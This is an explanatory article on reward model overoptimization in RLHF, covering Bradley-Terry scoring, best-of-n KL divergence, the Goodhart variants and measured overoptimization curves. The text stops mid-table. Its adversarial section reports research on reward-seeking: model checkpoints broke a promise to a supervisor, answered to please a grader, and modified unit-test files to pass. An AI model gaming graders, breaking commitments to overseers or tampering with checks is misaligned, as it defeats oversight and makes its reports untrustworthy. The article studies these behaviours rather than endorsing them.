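# Overoptimization of Reward Models Trained on Narrow, Synthetic Preferences

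## How a reward model is trained and used

A reward model is a machine-learned model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, which estimates how good people would judge the response to be. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods for making the answers of an already fluent language model more useful or safer. Most people can read two answers and pick the better one, although nobody has a formula for a good answer. RLHF therefore trains the reward model on a large number of these choices, then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher.

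The score only approximates what people want. If developers optimize a model too strongly for it, the score can keep rising while the quality of the answers levels off and then falls. Researchers call this overoptimization. How early it happens may depend on the comparisons used to train the reward model. Many preference datasets cover a narrow range of requests, and in many of them an AI system, rather than a person, chose the better answer.

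RLHF is part of post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on a large body of text. In the early recipes, developers fine-tuned the language model on example answers, trained a reward model on comparisons, and then optimized the language model against the reward model's score. The language model in this role is called the policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. Some post-training needs no reward model because, for mathematics or code, a program can compare the answer with a known solution or run unit tests. But Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, point out that simple rules often fail to capture complex human preferences, and in those cases developers still depend on a reward model's scores.

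### From one comparison to a score

For example, a developer might give the policy the prompt "Why does bread go stale?" and sample two responses. Response A is that the starch in the crumb recrystallizes. Response B is that the bread dries out, followed by three paragraphs on storage. A labeler reads both and marks A as better. The prompt, the two responses and the label make up one preference pair.

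Labelers often compare two responses on a scale of five or eight steps, from "A is much better" to "B is much better". A scale with an even number of steps doesn't allow ties. Developers commonly reduce the answer to a binary choice before training, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026). The label is also relative, so a wrong response may win because the other one is more wrong.

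To get from choices to scores, developers use a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assigns each item a hidden strength p, always positive, and sets the probability that a judge prefers A to B at p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). If one writes each strength as e raised to a score r, the formula becomes

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

which is the logistic function of the score difference. Suppose the reward model gives response A a score of 2.3 and response B a score of 1.3. The gap is 1, A's strength is e ≈ 2.72 times B's, and the predicted probability that a judge prefers A is 2.72 / 3.72, or 73%.

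Training adjusts the reward model so that it gives high probability to the labels that the judges actually supplied. The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability of the recorded label, here −log 0.73 ≈ 0.31. Other gaps between the preferred and the rejected response give these values:

| Score gap | Predicted preference | Training loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
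| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 |

Each pair changes the scores in proportion to one minus the predicted probability that the preferred response wins, so the pairs that the model ranks wrongly have the most effect, and those it already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little. The reward model is usually a language model with an added linear layer that converts the internal representation at the end of the response into a single number. According to Lambert, reward models are most commonly trained for only one pass over the data, because further passes lead to overfitting.

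Only differences between scores matter. Adding 10 to every score leaves every predicted preference unchanged, so a score of 2.3 means nothing by itself. Since both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, one could even add a different constant for each prompt without changing the loss. The gap between two scores reflects how often judges prefer response A, not how much better it is. A gap of 1 corresponds to 73% of judgments going to A. A slight advantage that every judge notices therefore produces a wider gap than a large advantage over which judges split.

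The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that each response has a single strength. Real preferences can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce that. *Lecture 8*, from the course that accompanies Lambert's book, lists circular preferences among the known imperfections of preference data, along with preferences that drift during labeling or depend on how the question was framed. It also notes that helpfulness, honesty and other qualities are all combined into one number.

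### Optimizing against the score

A trained reward model can score responses that no judge has seen, and developers use these scores in two main ways. Both maximize the proxy reward, which is the number the reward model outputs, rather than the judgment it approximates. Goodhart's law describes this situation, in which a measure loses its value once people make it a target.

The simpler method is best-of-n sampling. The policy produces n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. This leaves the policy's weights unchanged but changes the distribution of responses that reach the user. Researchers measure this change with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute it, they draw responses from the new policy π, take the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under π to its probability under the starting policy π₀,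 and average the results. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If π gives every response it produces twice the probability that π₀ gave it, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69 nats.

For best-of-n the usual formula is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the starting policy can be calculated from ranks. If each response's score is replaced by its percentile u among the starting policy's own responses, a single random draw is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1, so its density is 1. The best of n draws lies below u only if all n draws do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density at u is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of these densities over best-of-n draws, which equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 16 this is 2.77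 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats. It is 0.6 nats for four draws and 3.2 for 64, so the divergence grows slowly while the computation required grows in proportion to n.

The derivation doesn't depend on the quality of the reward model. Choosing the highest-scoring of sixteen samples gives a KL divergence of about 1.8 nats whether the reward model is excellent or useless, so KL divergence is a convenient axis for comparing reward models under equal optimization pressure.

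*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that the formula is an upper bound on the divergence, though many papers have treated it as exact. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same bound by another route. If a policy has only two possible outputs, each with probability one half, selection can at most return the better one every time, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The bound is close to the true divergence when the same response is unlikely to appear twice among the n draws, which is a reasonable assumption for long free-form answers but not for one-word replies. Beirami and colleagues also show that the reward model scores the selected response above a fresh draw from the starting policy at most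 n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 94% for n = 16.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. In each round the policy produces responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Left alone, this process can carry the policy a long way from where it started, to the point of repeated phrases or nonsense that happens to score well. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty and maximize

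average reward − β × KL(π‖π₀),

where β sets the price of each nat. In practice they estimate the divergence from the sampled responses, by comparing the log-probability that the current policy gives each response with the one a frozen copy of the starting model gives it. The penalty weighs most heavily on responses that the starting model would almost never have produced.

The policy that exactly optimizes this objective multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. With β = 1, a response that scores one point higher than another gains a factor of 2.7 in relative probability. With β = 0.1, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A small scoring error that is harmless at β = 1 can therefore decide the outcome at β = 0.1, although real training runs usually stop well short of the exact optimum. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning algorithms,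 which update the weights, tend to move the policy much further from the original model, as measured by KL, than best-of-n selection does.

The first RLHF work on language models adjusted β during training to keep the policy near a target divergence. A controller raised β when the policy had moved too far and lowered it when the policy had moved too little, by at most 2% per update. Developers later went back to a small constant. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still use a penalty of this kind as of 2026, but he notes in *Lecture 10* that the recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two recent models trained to work with tools, leave it out. He connects the penalty's declining role with the spread of rewards that a program can check, which he considers much less prone to overoptimization than reward models.

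### What "synthetic" can mean

In *Lecture 7*, Lambert defines synthetic data as any training data generated at least partly by another AI model, a definition he calls very broad. The term needs to be divided into narrower categories, because this definition covers almost every preference pair, including the one about bread, where a model produced both responses.

RLHF normally uses machine-written responses labeled by humans, and this is not a defect. Models phrase things differently, and Lambert calls it an important working assumption that the best pairs contain responses from the model in training or a closely related model, since those are the responses the reward model will have to score.

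Preference labels can also come from an AI judge, a model that replaces the person who chooses between responses. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, is the earliest documented large-scale use of this method. Developers show a language model the prompt, some written principles and two responses marked A and B, and ask which response better fits the principles. In the original version, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the tokens "A" and "B". Now the judge more commonly writes out its reasoning before choosing. A judge can also rate responses one at a time. UltraFeedback, the first prominent dataset of this type, pairs the highest-rated response to each prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. In all these cases the label may be wrong, meaning that the people responsible for the system would have chosen differently.

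Labels from a gold reward model exist only in experiments. The researcher picks a fixed reward model, treats its score as the truth, uses it to label pairs, and trains a second reward model, the proxy, on those labels. Because the labels match the gold score by construction, if the gold score falls while the proxy score rises, the cause must be what the proxy learned or how much optimization was applied, not poor labeling. However, the gold model's scores may not match anyone's intended values. Liu and colleagues use "gold" differently, for labels that humans verified, and use "silver" for labels from language models.

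Synthetic preferences are pairs whose labels come from a model instead of a person. The model can be an AI judge or a gold reward model, and evidence from each is useful for answering different questions.

### What "narrow" can mean

A preference dataset can be narrow in the kinds of prompt it contains or in the subjects those prompts cover. If every prompt is a short factual question, the reward model gets no training on long conversations, requests to summarize a document, or requests that a system ought to refuse. A dataset with an equal mix of questions, summaries and conversations can still be entirely about software. Lambert observes that the prompts developers collect dictate the range of topics in post-training, so both limits usually result from decisions made before labeling begins.

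Response styles can be narrow even when prompts and subjects are varied. This happens when all the responses come from one or two models, or share a similar length, tone and layout. The reward model is then trained on few answers that look different.

A limited choice of prompts or subjects causes problems when users ask for something new, which is called a prompt shift. A limited range of responses can cause problems even if the prompts never change, because optimization moves the policy toward responses that were rare or absent when the labels were collected. This is called a response shift, and the KL divergence gives a rough idea of its size. Coverage is how well the pairs represent the prompts and responses on which developers will use the reward model.

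Narrow and synthetic data often occur together, but neither implies the other. An AI judge can cheaply label a wide range of prompts, and an expensive human dataset may cover a single task. Reward models can also be too similar to one another, which no single dataset would show. Liu and colleagues examined the top 20 models on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and found that 16 shared the same base model, directly or indirectly, or had been fine-tuned on highly similar data, so agreement among them is weak evidence that they are right.

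### How common AI labels are

AI labels are attractive mostly because they cost less. Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, a single human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a label from a strong language model costs less than one cent. AI labels are also faster to get. A typical contract for human data runs for about six weeks, with weekly deliveries, and the buyer often throws out much of the early batches. AI judges are also more consistent than people, but Lambert's rule of thumb is that their labels have more bias as well as less noise.

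AI models became reliable judges roughly with GPT-4, and by Lambert's account AI feedback has since become a default method in post-training. Teams new to RLHF frequently skip human labeling. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu and colleagues), the largest recent survey of public preference data, gathers 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and describes existing datasets as often narrow in scope or synthetically labeled. It reserves all pairs with original human labels for its first stage, which accumulated roughly one million pairs, and leaves the rest for an automatic second stage. This suggests that human labels make up a small minority of the public supply, though the paper's description of the pipeline gives no exact share. Some of the remaining labels may come from automatic checks, such as pairing a correct mathematical answer with an incorrect one, rather than from an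 AI judge.

Their own pipeline combines human and automated labeling. Human annotators verified a small set of pairs using search engines and other tools, and language models labeled more pairs with similar human-labeled examples as context. Reward models then filtered most of the data without human involvement. The final reward models were trained on 26 million pairs.

According to Lambert, frontier laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and the balance between human and AI labels for their latest models is not public. NVIDIA, however, has documented combining purchased human preferences with AI feedback for its Nemotron models.

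## Why optimizing a proxy can defeat the aim behind it

Goodhart's law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who argued in a 1975 article on monetary policy that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers try to use it as a means of control. For example, a central bank might notice that one measure of the money supply rises and falls with inflation. If it then restricts that measure to hold inflation down, banks and their customers may move money into forms that the measure leaves out, and the relationship no longer holds. The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing in 1997 about the auditing of British universities.

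*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak law, under which over-optimizing the measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong law, under which it is harmful. When developers optimize against a reward model, the weak law describes the stage where quality levels off, and the strong law describes the stage where it falls.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as what happens when optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. It distinguishes four variants, which often occur together. In the regressional variant, selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for noise. In the extremal variant, selection reaches a region where the old relationship no longer holds. In the causal variant, the optimizer's intervention breaks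 the relationship, and in the adversarial variant, another agent with different goals does. To see how the variants differ, suppose a reward model has learned from its preference pairs to give longer answers higher scores.

### Regressional: selecting for noise

Suppose first that length has nothing to do with quality, and that the reward model measures quality correctly but also adds points for long responses and subtracts points for short ones. If a developer draws many responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, that response will tend to be both better and longer than average, because quality and length both raise the score. The part of the selection that favors length does nothing to improve quality.

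Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the waste. Let X be the true score, Z the noise and X̂ = X + Z the proxy score. If X and Z are independent and normally distributed, then

E[X | X̂ = x̂] = E[X] + (x̂ − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

The left side is the average true score of all responses with proxy score x̂. The fraction is the slope of the best straight-line prediction of X from X̂, which equals their covariance divided by the variance of X̂. Since the noise is independent, the covariance is Var(X), and the variance of the sum is the sum of the variances. If quality and length have equal variance, the slope is one half. A response that scores 4 points above the average proxy score has an expected true score 2 points above average, and length accounts for the other 2. If length contributes three times as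 much variance as quality, the same response has an expected true score only 1 point above average.

The loss grows with the amount of selection. If quality and the length bonus each have a standard deviation of 1, the best of 16 responses has an average proxy score of 2.5, of which 1.25 is quality. The best of 1,000 averages about 4.6, of which 2.3 is quality. The gap between score and quality nearly doubles, but quality also rises.

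Under these assumptions, more selection can never lower the true score. The fraction lies between 0 and 1 and is above 0 whenever quality varies, so a higher proxy score always predicts a higher true score. Gao and colleagues show that the formula also holds approximately for noise that stays within a narrow band. In their experiments, the true score rose and then fell, so they conclude that either the noise violated the assumptions or another variant was involved.

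Manheim and Garrabrant call the regressional effect unavoidable because every inexact measure has it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes it as apparently the easiest variant to beat, by using Bayes' rule. Both are right, because someone who knows the two variances can discount the score of 4 to a realistic estimate of 2, but the developer should still pick the highest-scoring response, and the discount doesn't recover the better answer that an exact measure would have found.

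### Extremal: leaving the range of the data

Now suppose that length does correlate with quality in the preference pairs. The responses run from 50 to 200 words, and the longer ones are better because they explain more. Past a certain length, though, responses become harder to follow. Let w be the length in hundreds of words and let true quality be 2w − w²/4, which peaks at 400 words. A reward model that fits a straight line through the two ends of its data will learn the score 0.25 + 1.375w.

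| Length in words | True quality | Learned score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 1.75 | 1.63 |
| 200 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 400 | 4.00 | 5.75 |
| 800 | 0.00 | 11.25 |
| 1,000 | −5.00 | 14.00 |

Within the range of the data, the line is almost exact and ranks every pair correctly. Optimization improves quality at first by moving the policy from 200 words toward 400. Beyond 400 words, the score keeps rising while quality falls, and an 800-word answer is no better than an empty one.

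In this case, the reward model fitted too simple a curve to too little data, which Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency. They distinguish it from a change in regime, in which the reward model learns the correct relationship for the region it has seen, but a different one holds elsewhere. For example, a chat window might cut off every answer at 1,000 words. A reward model fitted to responses of 50 to 200 words could not detect that cutoff, however carefully it was fitted.

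*Embedded Agency* likens the difference between the regressional and extremal variants to that between interpolation and extrapolation. The extremal variant is harder to anticipate because behavior changes sharply as optimization increases. It does not appear among typical responses, so a policy encounters it only by producing atypical ones. This is a response shift in the terms used for preference data.

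Gao and colleagues expect this variant to explain most of the fall in their experiments. They give answer length as an example, and say that optimized policies in their other experiments wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. Their attribution is an interpretation, because some kinds of noise can also produce a curve that rises and then falls.

### Causal: raising the symptom without the cause

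Length and quality can also go together because they share a cause. A writer who knows more about bread writes a longer and better answer. Gao and colleagues use this example, with informativeness as the common cause. The reward model learns to use length as a sign of informativeness, which is reliable as long as nobody lengthens answers just to raise the score. If the policy then learns to add two paragraphs of padding, the score rises but the answer contains no more information.

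Manheim and Garrabrant would call padding metric manipulation, since the policy sets the measured quantity directly. They describe two other forms of the causal variant. One is to intervene on an intermediate step. For example, if informative answers are long because they make many points, the policy can produce many trivial points. The other is to intervene on the common cause. If training makes every answer highly informative, the remaining differences in length come from other things, and length becomes a poor guide to which answer is better. The answers have improved, but optimizing further for length gains little.

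Whether the causal variant appears depends partly on the optimization method. Best-of-n sampling chooses among responses that the starting policy already writes. If the policy's longer responses tend to be more informative, the long responses that best-of-n selects will tend to be informative too. Reinforcement learning changes how the policy writes, so it can make responses longer without making them more informative. Best-of-n can also select long but uninformative responses, because the starting policy may already pad some of its answers, and a larger n makes it more likely that one of them is chosen.

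Gao and colleagues expect the causal variant to look much like the regressional one in their experiments, because in both cases some of the optimization goes toward something that adds no quality. In the simplest case, padding is useless but harmless. If it also makes the useful part of the answer harder to find, quality falls.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, an online reply to Garrabrant's post introducing the four variants, argues that "adversarial" is too broad to be a useful category and that the regressional variant doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection has some force for reward models, because with well-behaved noise the regressional variant only makes the score overestimate the quality of the answers, while overoptimization also requires the answers to get worse.

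### When the proxy leaves something out

The four variants describe mechanisms but don't establish when a proxy must fail. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) addresses this for proxies that reward only some of the attributes people value. In its model, resources are limited, so raising some attributes eventually lowers others. The paper gives conditions under which optimizing any such proxy indefinitely drives the true value arbitrarily low.

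Suppose a policy has 10 units of effort to divide between detail (x) and checking its facts (y), and the true value of the answer is log x + log y, so a good answer needs both. The reward model scores only detail. A policy that starts with 2 units on detail and 8 on checking has a true value of 2.8. Moving effort to detail raises the true value to 3.2 at an even split, but it then falls to 2.8 with 8 units on detail, about 0 with 9.9, and −4.6 with 9.999. The loss grows without limit as checking approaches zero, while the proxy score keeps rising. The end point is the same for any optimization method, because the proxy score is always highest at x = 10.

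This result depends heavily on its assumptions. If detail and checking didn't compete for effort, optimizing for detail wouldn't lead the policy to give up checking. If an unchecked answer still had some minimum value, the outcome couldn't fall below it. The worst outcome also requires optimization to continue indefinitely, which a KL penalty or early stopping would prevent. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that people can get better outcomes by updating the proxy during optimization.

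Unlike the proxy in this setup, a reward model takes the whole response as input, so it can take every attribute into account, though it may have learned to ignore some. Gao and colleagues note that a reward model that fails to depend on relevant features resembles a proxy that omits them, and they report that the curves in this theoretical work look very similar to the ones they measured.

### Why correct rankings are not enough

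An imperfect proxy is still safe to optimize if raising it never lowers the true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) calls such a proxy unhackable. It proves that if the policy can assign any probabilities to its actions, two reward functions that order policies differently can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, and a constant reward is useless for training.

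The condition is stricter than it sounds, and even a reward model that ranks every response correctly fails it. Take three answers to one prompt:

- a padded answer, with true value 0 and proxy score 0
- a short correct answer, with true value 1 and proxy score 2
- a long informative answer, with true value 3 and proxy score 3

A policy that gives the padded answer half the time and the informative answer the other half averages 1.5 on both the true reward and the proxy score. A policy that always gives the short answer has a true reward of 1 and a proxy score of 2. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy score and lowers the true reward, even though both measures rank the three answers in the same order.

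This works because the average reward is linear in the probabilities that the policy gives to each response. Suppose some change to the policy alters the average true reward but not the average proxy reward. Making that change in the direction that lowers the true reward, and adding a tiny step that raises the proxy, gives a policy that scores higher on the proxy but lower on the true reward. To rule out every such case, any change that leaves the average proxy reward the same must also leave the average true reward the same. If neither reward is constant, the proxy must then equal the true reward up to a positive scale factor and an added constant.

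The spacing of the scores therefore matters as well as their order. This is a problem for reward models trained on preference pairs, because the gaps between their scores reflect how much judges agree rather than how much better one response is than another.

The theorem has two limits. It assumes that the policy can assign any probabilities to its responses, and Skalse and colleagues show that nontrivial unhackable proxies always exist for a finite set of policies. If the policy in the example had to give the same one of the three answers every time, no change to it could raise the proxy and lower true reward. The theorem also shows only that a harmful change exists, not that training will make it. Best-of-n sampling and the exact optimum under a KL penalty both move probability toward higher-ranked responses, so if the proxy ranks the responses to a single prompt correctly, neither can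 lower true reward on that prompt. In practice, one set of weights serves every prompt, and an update can raise the proxy on one prompt by lowering quality on another, so the sizes of the gaps matter again.

### Rare responses with very large errors

The regressional formula assumed normal noise, under which very large errors almost never occur. Other distributions give different results. Suppose that quality is either +1 or −1 with equal probability, and that the error follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve whose tails thin out so slowly that huge errors are fairly common. The average quality of responses with proxy score t then works out as

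2t / (t² + 2).

Expected true quality peaks at 0.71 when the score is 1.4, then falls back toward the average, to 0.2 at a score of 10 and 0.02 at 100. It falls even though the noise is independent of true quality, because a moderately high score is good evidence of quality but an extremely high one is almost certainly due to error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that whether their weak or strong law applies depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, and that long tails favor a Goodhart effect.

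A KL penalty is meant to limit overoptimization by keeping the policy close to the starting model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this fails if the error in the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning roughly that the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential. Some policies can then reach an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the starting model.

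Suppose the reward model's error exceeds t with probability 1/t². Suppose also that a new policy behaves exactly like the starting one 99% of the time, and for the remaining 1% draws only from responses whose error exceeds 10,000. The average reward rises by 100 or more, but the KL divergence is only about 0.13 nats, less than a quarter of the 0.6 nats that the usual formula gives for best-of-4. If the policy instead draws 0.1% of its responses from those whose error exceeds a million, the reward rises by at least 1,000 and the KL divergence is about 0.02 nats. Using ever larger errors ever more rarely can raise the reward without limit while the KL divergence keeps falling. Average quality stays about the same, because nearly all the responses are ordinary ones.

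This strategy fails when the noise is normally distributed. The probability of an error above t shrinks roughly like e raised to −t²/2, so each additional point of average reward requires about t/2 nats of KL divergence, and this amount grows as the policy seeks larger errors. For light-tailed errors like these, Kwa and colleagues prove that the optimal policy's true utility can become arbitrarily high as developers loosen the KL penalty.

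They also tested whether the error in actual reward models is light-tailed or heavy-tailed. They measured the tails of the scores by adapting a discrete optimization method, which suits text because text consists of separate tokens. The results were consistent with light-tailed error. They warn that future sources of reward could have heavy-tailed error, since heavy-tailed distributions are common in real-world applications.

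This finding makes the catastrophic case less likely for the models measured, but it doesn't rule out ordinary overoptimization. In the table of answer lengths above, the error has no heavy tail and is only 11.25 points at 800 words, but it is largest where quality is falling. A light tail offers little protection against overoptimization if errors depend on quality in this way, and a preference for length would be such an error.

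### Adversarial: policies that act on beliefs about the grader

The cases so far can occur even if the policy has no information that a reward model exists. It pads its answers because padding raised its score during training. The adversarial variant requires an agent that knows about the measure and acts on that knowledge for its own ends. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the cobra effect, named after a story from colonial India in which the authorities offered a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Gao and colleagues wrote in 2022 that their models weren't powerful enough for adversarial strategies, and warned that the trends they measured might not hold once models were powerful enough.

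In July 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception, reported evidence on part of this question (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026). *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* studies reward-seeking, the extent to which a model forms a picture of its grader and adapts its behavior to what it thinks will score well. The grader can be a reward model in training, a scoring program in an evaluation or a monitor in deployment. A policy that pads its answers is reward-seeking by this definition if it does so because it has inferred that the grader rewards length, rather than out of habit. Such a policy would switch to short answers if it came to believe that the grader rewards brevity.

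The two policies write identical text as long as the grader rewards length, so no one can tell them apart by observing them in training. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the models' beliefs by training them on thousands of documents written by a language model, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, that presented a certain claim as true. Stating the claim in a prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model may disbelieve it or recognize the test.

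If a model learns that the grader rewards one style of code and then adopts that style, it may be following the grader, or it may have inferred that users want that style too. To distinguish the two, the researchers trained two copies of each model on documents describing what the grader rewards and what users prefer. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The second copy's documents reverse these preferences. The researchers then measured how much more often the first copy writes comprehensions than the second. A large positive gap means that the model follows the grader over the user.

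Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. They had trained one version to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right target for all three. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please the user showed small gaps in favor of the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training of that version. Their explanation is plausible because the original model already leaned toward the grader, but the validation is still incomplete.

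They then applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to follow the grader grew from the early to the late checkpoints, while its preferences between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on some evaluations and uncertain on others.

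The most striking result comes from a task in which the model must promise a supervisor never to use a certain tool and then finds that it can't finish without it. When the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, the late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time. When the documents reversed these preferences, it did so 9% of the time. An early checkpoint's rates were 40% and 24%. The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time even before it read any documents, so the main effect came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty, which made the model far more honest. A second task, in which the model faces pressure to falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

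Some checkpoints also wrote openly about their graders. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the shorter account on OpenAI's research blog, describes a late checkpoint that answered 4 when a request for a random odd number came with a stray block of data indicating that a grader rewarded even numbers.

The study supports only limited conclusions. It follows one training run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks, and the researchers had to adjust the documents and the training recipe extensively before the method worked. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in unmeasured ways. The most important limitation for reward models is that the grader in the documents is an automatic code scorer. The study shows that a policy's behavior can depend on its beliefs about what earns reward, which the adversarial variant requires, but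 it doesn't show a policy finding and exploiting the flaws of a reward model trained on human or synthetic preferences.

### Overfitting and reward tampering

Overfitting resembles overoptimization, but the two call for different checks. In overfitting, a reward model learns accidental features of its training pairs and does worse on new pairs of the same kind. Gao and colleagues point out that one can treat this as a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the proxy is the score on a finite sample and the goal is performance in general. A developer can detect overfitting by setting some pairs aside before training and testing the reward model on them. The straight-line reward model in the table would score perfectly on that test because it ranks every pair between 50 and 200 words correctly. Its failure appears only when the policy writes at lengths that no pair contained.

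Reward tampering is interference with the process that produces the reward. Padding answers exploits a reward model's errors without changing the model, whereas editing the scoring program or overwriting the stored score would earn a high reward however good the reward model was. Højmark and colleagues also studied two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on programming tasks with unit tests as the only check. Both learned to modify the test files. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in favor of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in the model based on gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in the one based on Kimi K2.5.

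Tampering requires access to the scoring process. Agents that can run code and edit files may have this access, but a policy that only returns text to a separate reward model normally does not. Overoptimization doesn't require it, because a policy can cause it just by writing answers.

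## Overoptimization measured against a known standard

To detect overoptimization, researchers need a second measure of quality that training doesn't optimize. In a video game, the score can serve as that measure. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) trained agents on nine Atari games without giving them the score. The agents maximized the output of a reward model, which had learned from comparisons between clips of play about 1.7 seconds long. In most runs, a program labeled each comparison by choosing the clip that earned more points, so the labels agreed with the true objective.

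Normally the reward model kept learning from clips of the agent's latest play. Ibarz and colleagues also froze a reward model from a successful run and trained a new agent against it from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward climbed while the game score collapsed. The frozen model did not give significantly better results than one that was still learning in any of the nine games, even though it was fully trained from the start. The new agents had probably found ways of playing that the earlier clips didn't contain, which would be a response shift. When labeling continued, the researchers saw only temporary drops in the score, because new labels marked an exploit as bad once it became common. Their published curves show a single training run per game. The research agenda *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018)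 reproduced the result and called such exploitation possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling.

Summaries have no built-in score, so people have to supply the second measure. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained policies to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. They optimized policies under different KL penalties against an early version of their reward model, which had 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 47,000 human comparisons. Halving the penalty coefficient from 0.10 to 0.05 moved the policy from 3.8 to 19 nats away from its starting point. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with those written by the original posters.

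In Stiennon and colleagues' study, light optimization against the reward model improved the summaries. With more optimization, labelers' preference fell increasingly below what the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preference. One of the overoptimized policies was 250 nats from its starting point, compared with 14 and 18 nats for the study's two final policies. Stiennon and colleagues note that the reward model had limited capacity and was trained on few comparisons, drawn from a fairly narrow range of summaries. They didn't repeat the experiment with a wider range, so it doesn't show how much the narrow range contributed to the decline. The reward model was still a better target than ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary. When they optimized ROUGE with best-of-n, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower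 level.

### A reward model in place of the labelers

Each point on a curve like this requires new human judgments, and detecting small differences in quality requires many of them. Gao and colleagues avoided collecting these judgments by using a gold reward model in place of human labelers. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

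A policy with 1.2 billion parameters wrote pairs of responses to a broad range of instructions, and the gold model labeled 100,000 pairs, always marking the response it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained each proxy on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized the policy against the proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and recorded the proxy and gold scores throughout. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1.

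Across these runs the gold reward rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues describe its course in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the gain in gold reward, and α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. This β is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient. In both formulas, α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimization erodes the gain.

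Setting the slope to zero gives the peak of each curve. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) with a height of α²/(4β). It returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and its height is β times that distance. It returns to zero at e ≈ 2.7 times that distance, which is about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

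Suppose, purely for illustration, that α is 0.8 for best-of-n and 0.5 for reinforcement learning, and that β is 0.2 for both.

| KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold gain, best-of-n | Gold gain, reinforcement learning |
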